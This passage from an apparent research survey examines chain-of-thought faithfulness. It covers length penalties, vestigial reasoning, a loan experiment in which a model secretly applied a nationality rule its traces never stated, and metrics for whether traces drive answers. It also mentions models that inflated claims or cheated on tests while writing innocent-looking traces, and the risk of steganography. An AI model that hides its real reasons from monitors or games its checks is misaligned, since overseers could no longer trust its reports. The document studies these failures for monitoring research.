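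Finally, the team let models earn the format reward with either style. The models began with a mixture and then settled on one style for the whole task. On mathematics, the 2B model settled on answering directly and the 7B model on reasoning, and each roughly matched or beat the better fixed strategy. Whether a task needs written steps therefore depends on the model as well as the task. Lanham and colleagues had found that bigger models often relied on their traces less, because they could do more without them. Here the smaller model dropped the trace because its written steps didn't help. A trace is probably most useful to a model that can write good steps but can't yet do without them.

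### Other tests on images

Li and colleagues' models had at most 7 billion parameters, and later studies more often test related questions than repeat the experiment. Several report similar results. *Think or Not?* (2025) tested a 3B model on AITZ, a set of smartphone tasks, and found that 52.1% of answers were correct with or without reasoning, while 14.5% were correct only without it. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-VL beats the reasoning version at several tasks, including understanding documents and locating objects.

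*See2Think* (2026) looked at reasoning through intermediate pictures instead of text. On flat diagrams, especially geometry and visual puzzles, models did best when they worked directly from the original image. In 3D scenes, planning actions worked slightly better than the other approaches. Correctly drawn intermediate pictures sometimes helped very little, even though corrupted ones measurably hurt performance. A model can depend on a step without gaining much from it, as the older chat assistant did on LogiQA.

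*VisRes Bench* (2025) is the main evidence that reasoning helps with visual tasks. Turning reasoning on improved every model at all three levels of its visual reasoning test, and without it open-weight models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the comparison switched reasoning off in models that were already trained, and these may do badly without a trace on tasks they could have learned to do without one. The test problems are also harder than identifying a flower. Two training methods try to account for such differences between tasks. *ThinkWise* (2026) adjusts the depth of reasoning to the difficulty of the task and the model's uncertainty about the image, and *Artemis* (2025) keeps the reasoning but gives it a structure suited to visual tasks.

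### The Kimi length reward

None of the rewards in Li and colleagues' experiments put a price on length. The best-known reward that does comes from Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For each problem, the model writes several responses. If response *i* has *L<sub>i</sub>* tokens, and the shortest and longest responses in the group have *L*<sub>min</sub> and *L*<sub>max</sub>, the team computes

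$$b_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

A correct response receives *b<sub>i</sub>* as its length reward. A wrong response receives *b<sub>i</sub>* or zero, whichever is lower, so it can be penalized for being long but not rewarded for being short. If all the responses are equally long, the length reward is zero. The team multiplies the length reward by a chosen weight and adds it to the reward for correctness.

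In a group of three responses with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the fraction for the 2,000-token response is 1,000 / 2,000, so *b* is zero. The totals below assume a weight of 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

| Tokens | Length reward if correct | Total if correct | Length reward if wrong | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
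| 3,000 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The longest correct response still earns more than any wrong one, so the model can't increase its reward by giving a shorter but wrong answer. If all three responses are correct, the length reward puts the shortest 0.5 above the group's average and the longest 0.5 below, whereas every advantage would otherwise be zero. On problems the model always solves, training therefore acts only on length.

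The scale is also relative, so shorter correct responses earn more however short they all are. Correct responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens would earn the same three rewards, and so would responses of 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002.

The Kimi team found that the length penalty could slow early training, so they trained without it at first and switched it on later. They also used it in a separate stage to produce a model with short traces. That model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens, while the version with long traces scored 77.5%.

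### What the penalty removes

If the model always solves the problem in the earlier 2,000-token example, and it cuts 200 tokens while the rest of the group stays the same, its length reward rises from 0 to 0.1 and a correct answer receives a reward of 1.1. If the 200 tokens were padding, accuracy doesn't change and the expected reward rises by the full 0.1. If they contained a useful step, the cut still raises the expected reward as long as the model is right more than 1/1.1 of the time, or about 91%. Padding tends to go first because removing it doesn't reduce accuracy. Useful steps follow when the saving in length outweighs the loss in accuracy.

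Length penalties complicate monitoring because they can remove steps that are useful to a reader but that the model can manage without writing. A model that has learned to compute 17 × 20 within its layers can drop "340" as easily as "let me check my work". Neither cut lowers accuracy, so the reward doesn't favor making one before the other. Falling accuracy can show that a penalty has started to remove steps the model needed, but not that it has removed steps only the reader needed.

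The first text that a length penalty removes seems to include a lot of padding. *Leash* (2025) used an adjustable penalty to shorten a small distilled model's responses by 62.7%, and accuracy rose by 0.8 points. Phrases about rethinking became much rarer, while planning and summaries remained. That is encouraging, though the remaining planning can also be formulaic.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, looked for the point where shortening the reasoning begins to reduce accuracy. They trained many versions of three small models with different length penalties. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. With Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best penalized version scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% using more than 12,000.

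The study suggests that some of the reasoning beyond 6,600 tokens was useful. When the researchers sampled many responses to each problem, the most common answer was right more often as reasoning got longer, even where ordinary accuracy had levelled off or fallen. Longer reasoning moved the models toward the right answer on more problems, but their individual answers also varied more. When reasoning was shortest, the most common answer was right less often, as one would expect if the penalty had removed necessary work. The length at which accuracy peaked also differed between models. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version without a penalty did as well as the best penalized version or slightly better.

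A token budget that is slightly too tight can lower accuracy by only a small amount. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) compared training budgets for a 1.5B model. With a budget of 5,120 tokens, the model scored 87.6% on MATH-500, using an average of 1,868 tokens, and 62.9% on a set of olympiad problems, using an average of 2,969. With a budget of 6,144, it scored 88.8% and 63.4%, using 1,874 and 3,116 tokens. The tightest budget gave the shortest responses and the lowest scores on both, 86.6% and 61.1%.

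Length penalties can also cause larger failures. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, tested several length rewards on another 1.5B model. Average length first fell quickly, from about 6,000 tokens to about 2,000 in one example, and then levelled off while accuracy continued to change. The Kimi-style penalty did best when the test allowed only 2,000 tokens. When the test allowed 32,000, it led to what the team calls "reasoning collapse", and the model could no longer make good use of the extra tokens. Testing only with a tight limit would not have revealed this problem.

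Wu and colleagues also caused collapses by changing which examples they trained on. These runs used a simpler reward, 1 for a correct answer within 4,000 tokens and 0 otherwise. When they trained only on problems that the model solved at most half the time, lengths collapsed and accuracy dropped, apparently because there were too few successes to offset the pressure to be short. In another run, they excluded all wrong answers from the updates. This left only short correct answers, which earned a reward, and long correct answers, which didn't, and the model eventually stopped reasoning altogether. The problems still required reasoning, but the remaining examples included no short answers that were wrong.

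### More selective penalties and effort settings

Much of the 2026 work on efficient reasoning tries to avoid this by applying the length penalty more selectively. The method in *Shorten After You're Right* (2026) penalizes only correct responses, starts only once accuracy is improving steadily, and allows some length beyond the shortest correct response. Average response length during training fell by 40% on logic problems, with a 14-point gain in performance, and by 33% on mathematics, with no loss in performance.

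*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that a uniform length penalty falls equally on essential and superfluous steps, which is another form of the credit-assignment problem. Its method adjusts the penalty for individual tokens. It spares tokens where the model's next-token prediction is especially uncertain, since these often mark the start of another round of checking, but only up to the length of an efficient response from the same group. Beyond that length, it penalizes them. Across eight benchmarks, responses became up to 52.9% shorter and average accuracy rose by up to 3.8%. Shorter responses reduce the cost of running the model, but neither length nor accuracy measures how much a reader can still learn from the remaining reasoning.

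Users can now also choose how much reasoning to pay for. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released that July, which came in three sizes with roughly five or six effort settings each. One simple way to train such a setting is to put a token budget *B* in the prompt and use the reward

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|L - B|$$

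where *L* is the length of the response and α sets the strength of the penalty. This reward penalizes a response for being too short as well as too long. A model with a large budget and an easy question would therefore gain by writing filler, so a long trace at a high setting needn't contain more work.

OpenAI found that its models were easier to monitor when they thought for longer. A smaller model at high effort could also come close to the capability of a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor, but it needed more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions about their answers and gave the monitor the new reasoning, which helped most when the original effort was low. If a model reasons too briefly at low effort, a user can run it again at a higher setting. A length penalty in training changes the model itself, so a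 higher setting may not bring the missing steps back.

### Skipped steps and unseen steps

When a trace gets shorter because the task didn't require it, as in image classification, the monitor loses no information that the model was using. The change may even help the monitor, because the traces that disagreed with the final answer were often wrong. Neither the longer trace nor the shorter one shows how the model recognized the flower.

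When training penalizes length, a step may disappear from the reasoning because it was padding or because the model stopped doing it. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a write-up of experiments by Luc Feron and a colleague, describes a model that stopped doing a useful step. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a penalty on long correct answers, then asked it to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained exactly one. Before training, the model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. Afterwards it was right 84% of the time, and in half of the failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once and found nothing. A monitor could catch this because the shortcut was visible in the trace. Prompting the model to go step by step brought the old method back.

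Shorter traces aren't necessarily less honest. In the same experiments, when a planted hint changed the penalized model's answer, its trace was more likely to admit relying on the hint, and the change in length alone didn't account for the increase. The write-up doesn't explain why, and predicts that the trend will break down at some point. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also warns that training with room for longer responses may limit gains in monitorability even when it improves performance. But OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline.

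A step that the model still performs but no longer writes is harder to monitor. Suppose a model used to write that it was adding 340 and 68 to get 408, but after training with a length penalty it writes only the answer. If a professor's guess of 418 then sways the model, a reader sees only the wrong total, with no false intermediate product to check. To find out whether the model is doing such work unseen, someone has to test its no-CoT capability by asking for the answer without a trace.

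## Loan approvals: reasoning habits that outlive their use

Without a length penalty to reward shorter reasoning, a model can keep writing sentences it no longer needs. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph (2025) called these sentences vestigial reasoning, partly to explain a small experiment on loan approvals. The model's traces in that experiment never gave the real reason for its decisions. The experiment demonstrates unfaithful reasoning well, but is a weaker demonstration of useless reasoning because the model turned out to be using its traces.

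### A rule the traces never stated

In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, to approve or reject invented applications for a $5,000 loan. Each application gave the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. In the main experiment, the correct decision was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The prompt didn't include this rule. It instructed the model to act as a loan officer, assess whether the applicant would repay, and write an analysis before recommending "approve" or "reject".

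The team used GRPO with eight responses per application. A response could earn 2 points for the right recommendation and up to 1 more for using the tags and giving a valid answer. The content of the analysis earned no points. The model learned the rule within about 150 updates and followed it on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications.

The model used the word "Canadian" or "American" in 42.8% of responses before training and 43.9% afterwards, usually when it restated the applicant's details at the start. It never gave nationality as a reason.

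The trained model's stated reasons changed to fit the applicant's nationality. Arditi and colleagues gave it two applications from a 65-year-old administrator who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned, identical except for nationality. For the Canadian, the model called the shortfall a minor concern and the loan small compared with his income. For the American, it called the same shortfall financial strain and the same loan a significant portion of his income, and added that he might soon retire. Each trace looks reasonable alone, so a monitor would have to compare them to notice that the standard had changed. Counting approvals by nationality would expose the rule without anyone reading a trace, but only if someone thought to do it.

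The team also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income (income minus expenses). The model learned nearly all of them, but did not fully learn to approve only applicants with no more than a high school degree. GPT-4o mini judged whether each trace mentioned the deciding attribute and whether it used that attribute to justify the decision. When gender was the rule, the share of traces mentioning it rose from about 75% to 98%. But for most rules, traces still seldom gave the deciding attribute as a reason. The main exception was the rule approving applicants with positive net income, which a real loan officer might well use.

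After training, the model argued slightly more often from attributes when doing so had tended to accompany right answers before training, and slightly less often when it had tended to accompany wrong ones. The original model didn't argue from nationality, so training had no such arguments to reinforce.

The reverse rule, approving only applicants with negative net income, produced stranger reasoning. The traces described surpluses as too small to support a loan and deficits as too small to matter. GPT-4o mini counted both descriptions as using net income because it evaluated one trace at a time and couldn't detect the inconsistency. The team therefore thinks its figures probably overstate how faithful the traces were.

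Arditi and colleagues call the research incomplete and "not up to the rigorous standards of a publication". They tested one model, whose earlier training as a chat assistant may have discouraged it from openly giving nationality or gender as a reason. The rules were also simple enough to apply without written reasoning, so the results don't show that a model could hide a complicated strategy in the same way.

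### Whether the trace carried the decision

The team next checked whether the recommendation came from the trace or directly from the application. They took 1,200 responses whose traces didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, kept the old trace, and had the model make its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, whereas all of them would have reversed if the model had ignored its trace.

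Nationality therefore influenced the tone of the trace, and the tone largely determined the recommendation. The trace was causally important, and a reader could easily predict the decision from it, but it did not faithfully reflect the reasons for that decision.

Readers of the post questioned how much the 85% meant. Many traces ended by saying whether the applicant was likely to repay, so the model only had to copy its own conclusion. In response, Arditi ran two more tests, this time letting the model continue reasoning after the nationality was changed.

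| What the model kept | Recommendations that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Whole trace, with no chance to add to it | about 85% |
| Whole trace, with the option to continue | 75% |
| First half of the trace, then new reasoning | about 37% |

In one case, the model added a single sentence and reversed its recommendation. But even with half a trace, the model kept the original decision in more than a third of cases where the application now supported the opposite one.

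One commenter argued that this reliance on the trace was fragile because the model had effectively decided before it started writing, and the trace was just a convenient place to store the decision. The commenter predicted that with longer training or noisier traces, the model would learn to use only the nationality, which is always reliable. Arditi agreed that the trace stored the decision, but pointed out that the model hadn't learned to ignore the trace, even though it could have.

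### How a useful phrase becomes a leftover

Biddulph had expected reinforcement learning to make traces efficient, with every token serving a purpose. The post instead compares training to evolution, which leaves behind vestigial organs.

Suppose a Canadian applicant has a small shortfall, and a model early in training approves the loan half the time. It approves more often after writing that the shortfall is minor. Some of its responses open with "I will consider several key factors", which has no effect on the decision. The table shows eight invented responses, scored with the rewards from the loan experiment. All use the required format, so a correct recommendation earns 3 points and an incorrect one earns 1.

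| Response | Calls the shortfall minor | Opens with "key factors" | Recommendation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | approve | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | yes | yes | approve | 3 | +1 |
| 3 | yes | no | approve | 3 | +1 |
| 4 | yes | no | reject | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | no | yes | approve | 3 | +1 |
| 6 | no | yes | reject | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | no | no | reject | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | no | no | reject | 1 | −1 |

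The mean reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. The advantages of the four responses that call the shortfall minor add up to +2, and those of the other four add up to −2. So the update makes the phrase more likely and also makes "approve" more likely after the phrase.

Response 5 approved the loan without the phrase, and the update makes that more likely too. Approving is right for every Canadian, so over many updates the model can learn to go straight from "Canadian" to "approve". Once it has, all eight responses earn 3 points with or without the phrase, so every advantage is zero. The updates then stop pushing the model to either use or drop the phrase, so it stays in the responses.

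Biddulph describes this as a race between explicit and implicit reasoning, and suggests that the mix of traces stays as it was when training converged. This would also explain why, in Anthropic's tests with leaked answers, the share of traces that mentioned the leak stopped rising during training.

"Fixed" is slightly too strong for the loan experiment, because its training included a small drift penalty that would slowly pull the phrase back toward its original frequency. But the penalty wouldn't remove phrases that the chat model used from the start, and much of the loan analysis consists of such phrases.

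### Phrases that spread by luck

The "key factors" opening also scores +2 in the table, but only by luck, and luck averages out over many groups. If the model stayed the same over 100 such groups, the useful phrase would total about +200, while the opening's total would typically be within about 15 of zero. So luck alone is a poor explanation for a habit that spreads steadily through a long training run.

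Text that regularly accompanies success without causing it is a harder case. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) suggests that a model might happen to repeat a word after some good reasoning, get the answer right, and so become more likely to repeat itself the next time it reasons well. 1a3orn calls such text a spandrel, a biological term for a by-product that evolution did not select for its own sake. But averaged over many samples, the update reinforces the repetition only if the model succeeds more often with it than without it. If the good reasoning has already settled the answer, the success rate is the same either way. In the long run, then, the reward favours a phrase only if writing it makes success more likely. Biddulph's summary, that training reinforces reasoning that correlates with reward, blurs the distinction between accompanying success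 and causing it.

Real training runs don't average perfectly, though. The model changes after every update, and *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how updates from a limited number of samples can produce rich-get-richer effects. A behaviour that happens to appear early becomes more common, which gives it more chances to be rewarded. Rewards can also change behaviour without tracking correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) improved the mathematical reasoning of certain models with rewards that had little, no or negative correlation with the right answer. A habit rewarded early by chance might therefore persist, and some habits might spread for reasons unrelated to whether they help.

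If a phrase spread because it was useful, it should tend to reappear when researchers repeat the training from the same starting model, and removing it should lower accuracy early in training but not late. Phrases that spread by luck should differ between runs, become rarer when training uses larger groups of responses, and make no difference to accuracy at any stage. 1a3orn predicts that removing spandrels from a trained model would hurt performance slightly or not at all, but that is also true of a phrase that was once useful, so researchers can't distinguish the two by testing the finished model.

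### Forcing an answer without the trace

Biddulph predicted that the trained loan model would make similar decisions if it had to answer immediately. Arditi tested this and found that the model followed the nationality rule 99.5% of the time with a reasoning trace. Without a trace, it did so 73.6% of the time under the original prompt, which still asked for an analysis, and 81.3% of the time under a prompt that asked only for a recommendation.

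Biddulph concluded that the reasoning was vestigial and attributed the lost accuracy to the unfamiliar format. The difference between the two prompts suggests that format does matter. But guessing would score 50% here. If the model could produce the right decision for some applicants and guessed for the rest, a score of 81.3% means it could do so for about 63% of them, and 73.6% means about 47%. It had learned to decide directly from the application, but less accurately than when it wrote the trace first.

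This fits the swap tests. A commenter on the loan experiment suggested that hints about the decision were spread fairly evenly through the trace, perhaps as a tally of words such as "deficit" and "unexpected". The model could then build up a firm recommendation from a weak initial lean. In a footnote, Biddulph describes something similar, in which a model might write an indicator in its trace and read it back later, and treats that as internal reasoning "with extra steps". But an indicator that the model still reads is not vestigial, even if other readers learn little from it.

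A commenter on Biddulph's post described a clearer case. A model filing reimbursement claims was rewarded for getting more money and penalized for openly planning to lie in its reasoning trace. It learned to inflate its claims while writing traces that looked entirely innocent, and deleting the trace had no effect. Because the penalty applied to the trace, the training wasn't purely outcome-based.

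*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) partly supports Biddulph's account. Reasoning traces got longer as performance improved, peaked, and then shrank as the models internalized the task. After training, the models performed as well without reasoning. They had learned to answer directly, as Biddulph would expect, but much of the unneeded text disappeared instead of staying.

### Objections and replies

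One commenter doubted that vestigial reasoning would survive if training rewarded only outcomes, strongly penalized length, and used inputs like those the model was later tested on. Some of Biddulph's examples don't meet these conditions. In one, OpenAI penalized a coding model for writing about plans to cheat on its tests, and the model wrote long, apparently sincere attempts to solve the problem before cheating anyway. The loan experiment had no length penalty, but it met the other two conditions, since the reward ignored the content of the trace and the test applications resembled the training ones.

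Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably remove vestigial text, but advised against one because it might encourage steganography, in which a model hides messages in ordinary-looking words. A penalty could increase that risk by rewarding the model for packing more information into each word, or reduce it by leaving less room for a message spread thinly across a long trace.

Another commenter asked about problems too long to solve in one step, such as a 20-line proof. Biddulph expected vestigial text there too. A model might learn to do five lines' worth of work at each step but still write out all 20. It would need a written trace, but many of the lines would be unnecessary, and cutting the trace at different points could give very different impressions of how much the reasoning mattered.

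The same commenter asked why OpenAI's model kept its long attempts under the penalty, when a model trained without the penalty learned to announce the cheat and get on with it. Biddulph replied that traces may tend to start with some obvious planning, and that planning an honest solution was the only kind the penalty allowed. Biddulph also allowed that the two runs might simply have differed by chance. That second answer would fit almost any result, which makes the example weak support for the hypothesis. (Biddulph doesn't apply the hypothesis to everything odd in a trace, and in a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* attributes the strange vocabulary of OpenAI's o3 to something more like language drift.)

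Biddulph also argued that vestigial text is worth keeping because it gives "unreliable but possibly-useful information" about what the model would once have considered, whereas a length penalty on the loan task would probably leave no trace at all. That seems right for a rule the model used to state openly, but vestigial text is less help with the nationality rule, which the model never stated. A reader who treated those traces as a record of the model's earlier thinking would learn about shortfalls and job security, but not about the rule that decided the loans.

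### Testing whether the text is still in use

Researchers could tell vestigial text from text that the model still uses by saving copies of the model throughout training and testing the same phrase in each. Deleting the phrase is a crude test, since a model that has always written a certain kind of text may do slightly worse without it just because the input looks unfamiliar. Jozdien raises this problem in a comment on 1a3orn's post.

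A better test uses text the model writes itself. Researchers would cut a trace just before the phrase, sample many continuations, and compare how often the model is right when it writes the phrase and when it writes something else. If the phrase is vestigial, it should improve accuracy in early copies of the model but make no difference in late ones. If the late copies still use the phrase, it should improve their accuracy too.

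The loan model might pass this test for any single phrase and still depend on its trace, because a sentence about stable employment can have the same effect on its decision as one about a minor shortfall. The whole trace therefore needs testing too, for example by replacing it with an analysis that the original chat model wrote for the same applicant. That analysis would be fluent and in the usual format but wouldn't reflect the nationality rule. If the trained model still followed the rule 99.5% of the time, its own traces would be vestigial. The swap tests suggest that its accuracy would fall sharply.

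## Forty puzzle tasks: when accuracy improves but the reasoning does not

The loan experiment tested one model on one kind of decision. Yu and colleagues presented a broader test at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They gave small chat models outcome-based training on 40 puzzle tasks. Before and after training, they measured how much the answers depended on the traces and how much an outside reader could recover from the traces. Accuracy improved, but on nearly half of the tasks the answers depended less on the traces after training. This is good evidence that rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably produce useful traces, but weaker evidence for the paper's explanation that the models had effectively decided on their answers before they began to write.

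### How far the answer moves

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) compares the probability of the model's original answer at each cut in its trace with the probability after the whole trace, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and averages the results. For two probabilities *p* and *q*, this divergence is

$$\text{JS} = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Suppose the original answer has probability 0.1 at some cut and 0.9 after the whole trace. The midpoint is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so this cut contributes 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the probability had already been 0.9 at the cut, the contribution would be zero.

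CIR averages over all the cuts, so it depends on when the probability changes as well as how much. These are the scores for five invented traces.

| Probability of the original answer | CIR (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 throughout | 0 |
| 0.1 for the first tenth of the trace, then 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 for the first half, then 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 until the last few tokens, then 0.9 | about 0.53 |
| 0.1 throughout | 0 |

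CIR is zero for both the model in the first row, which was confident before it wrote anything, and the model in the last row, which was still unsure after writing a trace that didn't help.

### What a second reader can recover

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) is measured by giving the trace to another model, which the paper calls a verifier, after deleting the answer wherever it appears word for word. The trace scores 1 if the verifier reaches the same answer with and without the question, and 0 otherwise. The verifier was told to follow the trace exactly, use no outside knowledge, and reply "no answer found" if it got stuck.

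One task was solving simple equations. For 91*a* + 101 = 2103, a trained model wrote that 91*a* = 2002, *a* = 2002/91, and *a* = 22. With the 22 deleted, a reader can still divide 2002 by 91, so the trace should pass. Another task asked how two people in a family were related. In one case the whole trace was "Lucas is the father of James. Therefore, Lucas is James' father." With the word "father" deleted, a reader can't work out the relationship. The trace should fail, even though anyone who read the original could predict the model's answer. SR therefore measures whether the trace contains the steps needed to work out the answer, which is a stricter requirement than letting a reader predict it.

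In other ways the measure is lenient. A strong verifier can fill in missing steps, and it doesn't have to judge whether the steps are valid. Taken literally, the scoring rule gives a 1 to a trace so vague that the verifier returned "no answer found" both times. This was probably uncommon, since scores on many tasks were near zero. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the verifier and got almost the same results with GPT-4.1 mini (a correlation of 0.97). Both are small OpenAI models, so a human reader's results might differ more.

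### Forty training runs

The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 automatically generated puzzle types. The team chose ones that Qwen2.5-3B, the main model, solved only some of the time, and preferred tasks with many possible answers over yes-or-no questions. The selection included ciphers, small sudoku grids, geometry, shortest paths and rearranging matrices. For each task, the team trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 examples, allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. A program scored each answer between 0 and 1. The team repeated the training with the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 and with Llama 3.2 3B.

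With the main model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. The fact that a model had this training is therefore a poor guide to whether its traces became more or less important to its answers.

A task's score before training was a better guide to its score afterwards. The rank correlation between scores before and after training was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR, where 1 would mean that the order of the tasks didn't change. We would expect this, because GRPO can reinforce a useful step only if the model writes one in some of its eight attempts at a question. Lu's *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* found a similar dependence in models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Outcome-based training reduced errors in their intermediate probability calculations only if they were competent enough to begin with.

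CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Among tasks with smaller gains, 63% had a lower SR after training. Yu and colleagues suggest that very large gains are hard to achieve without real reasoning. This seems plausible, but the relationship between accuracy and the two measures varied a lot with model size.

| Model | Correlation of accuracy gain with change in CIR | Correlation of accuracy gain with change in SR |
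|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 (not significant) | 0.17 (not significant) |

The 50-point line shouldn't be taken as a sharp boundary either. When the team trained on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose by only 45 points, from 11% to 56%, but CIR still rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

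The MATH run also shows why a better score may not mean better reasoning. One question asks for the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ −|*x*| + 3. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), so its area is 4.5. The trained model's trace, which the paper presents as an example of clearer and more detailed reasoning, describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). It calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 and also gets 4.5. The trace would earn full marks, and a verifier following it would reach the same number, so the wrong shape would go undetected.

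*Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports more favourable results for outcome-based training. It found that the causal links between reasoning and answer grew stronger throughout training, and that reasoning models trained this way had sounder causal structure than ordinary or distilled models. This needn't conflict with the results of Yu and colleagues, who also found improvement on MATH and on many of the puzzles. But an average over tasks where reasoning helps would not reveal its decay on other tasks.

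### Geometry and matrices

On the advanced geometry problems, the main model learned to write down slopes, the equations of lines, and the point where the lines cross. Each step supplies a number that the next one uses. CIR and SR both rose, as one would expect if the model was using the numbers it had written.

On the matrix task, the model had to apply a list of operations to a grid of numbers, such as removing a column or mirroring the grid along its diagonal. After training, a typical trace said that the model needed to carry out the operations "step-by-step", then listed them in order (remove the third column, replace the 8s with 6s, remove the second row) without ever writing out the resulting grid. The model's accuracy had improved, but the trace was close to a paraphrase of the question, so a reader would have to carry out all the operations to check the answer.

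Other traces contained even less reasoning. On mini sudoku, the model restated the rules and wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers. On futoshiki, a puzzle in which the numbers in a grid must satisfy "greater than" and "less than" signs, it wrote that the player "needs to solve the Futoshiki puzzle". Llama's futoshiki trace ended up as "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt. These are clear cases of ritualistic reasoning, in which the model keeps the reasoning section but writes no reasoning in it.

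The type of task alone doesn't determine the outcome, though, since the appendix on additional models describes a geometry run with the opposite result. When asked for the orthocentre of a triangle (the point where its three altitudes meet), the model at first explained what an altitude is and that it had to find where the altitudes intersect. By the end of training, it wrote only "Use the formula for the orthocenter", followed by labels for the corners.

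GRPO's division by response length doesn't seem to be responsible. The team retrained models of all three Qwen sizes on five tasks with Dr. GRPO, which removes that division, and the traces were much the same. The mini sudoku trace was identical word for word. Trace length was a better guide to CIR and SR here than it is for long mathematical traces. In the 1.5B model, longer traces had higher CIR (correlation 0.70) and higher SR (0.59), probably because many of the low-scoring traces were a sentence or two long and had no room for any working.

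### Training without reasoning

If the traces weren't helping, models should be able to learn the same tasks without them. Yu and colleagues tested this with a second set of training runs that differed only in the prompt, which made the model answer immediately after the question. Li and colleagues had used nearly the same control for image classification.

The team separated the tasks on which the reasoning model finished with both CIR and SR below 0.15. On these tasks, it was on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than a model trained to answer directly. On the remaining tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. Low scores on the two measures therefore identify tasks where training the model to reason brought no benefit. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because it doesn't depend on cutting traces or on a verifier's output.

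Written steps would have helped a good deal on at least some of those tasks, although the paper suggests that models solve them without needing reasoning at all, as they apparently do with flowers and car models. On eight of the tasks with the lowest scores, ordinary outcome-based training levelled off at an average accuracy of only about 30%. When the team first taught the model to write proper working for the same tasks, accuracy reached roughly 50% to 63%. The model trained on outcomes alone never found those steps and improved as far as it could by some other route.

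### A few worked examples

That teaching stage is the first of two remedies in the paper. The eight tasks were rotating matrices, manipulating matrices, a binary matrix task, counting bits, bitwise arithmetic, mini sudoku, futoshiki and tsumego (problems from the board game Go). The team asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to solve examples as if teaching a student, writing out every intermediate step. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Qwen2.5-3B to imitate these traces, leaving out the final answers so that it would learn the method instead. After that, they gave it ordinary outcome-based training.

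| Expert traces | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Both measures fell during reinforcement learning without expert traces, CIR from about 0.1 and SR from about 0.2, but kept rising when expert traces were used. The reward was the same in every run, so an outcome-based reward can strengthen useful reasoning or let it weaken, depending on what the model writes when reinforcement learning begins.

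Even two examples made a large difference to SR, though two examples can't teach a model much about Go or bitwise arithmetic. This suggests that useful traces weren't very far outside what the model normally writes, whereas the paper's hypothesis is that they were too far outside. The model could probably already produce this kind of working, but did so too rarely for the reward to reinforce it. After 64 examples and further reinforcement learning, it wrote out the starting matrix, reversed each row to get 5 5 8 and 4 6 7, and cropped the result to the last two columns.

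Some of the gain in SR is to be expected, since o3-mini was explicitly prompted for reasoning that a verifier could follow. The rise in accuracy is harder to explain by the prompt. It is also unclear how far these benefits depend on the choice of training examples.

### Paying for better scores

The other remedy needs no expert. The team added one of the two measures to the reward for each response:

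$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

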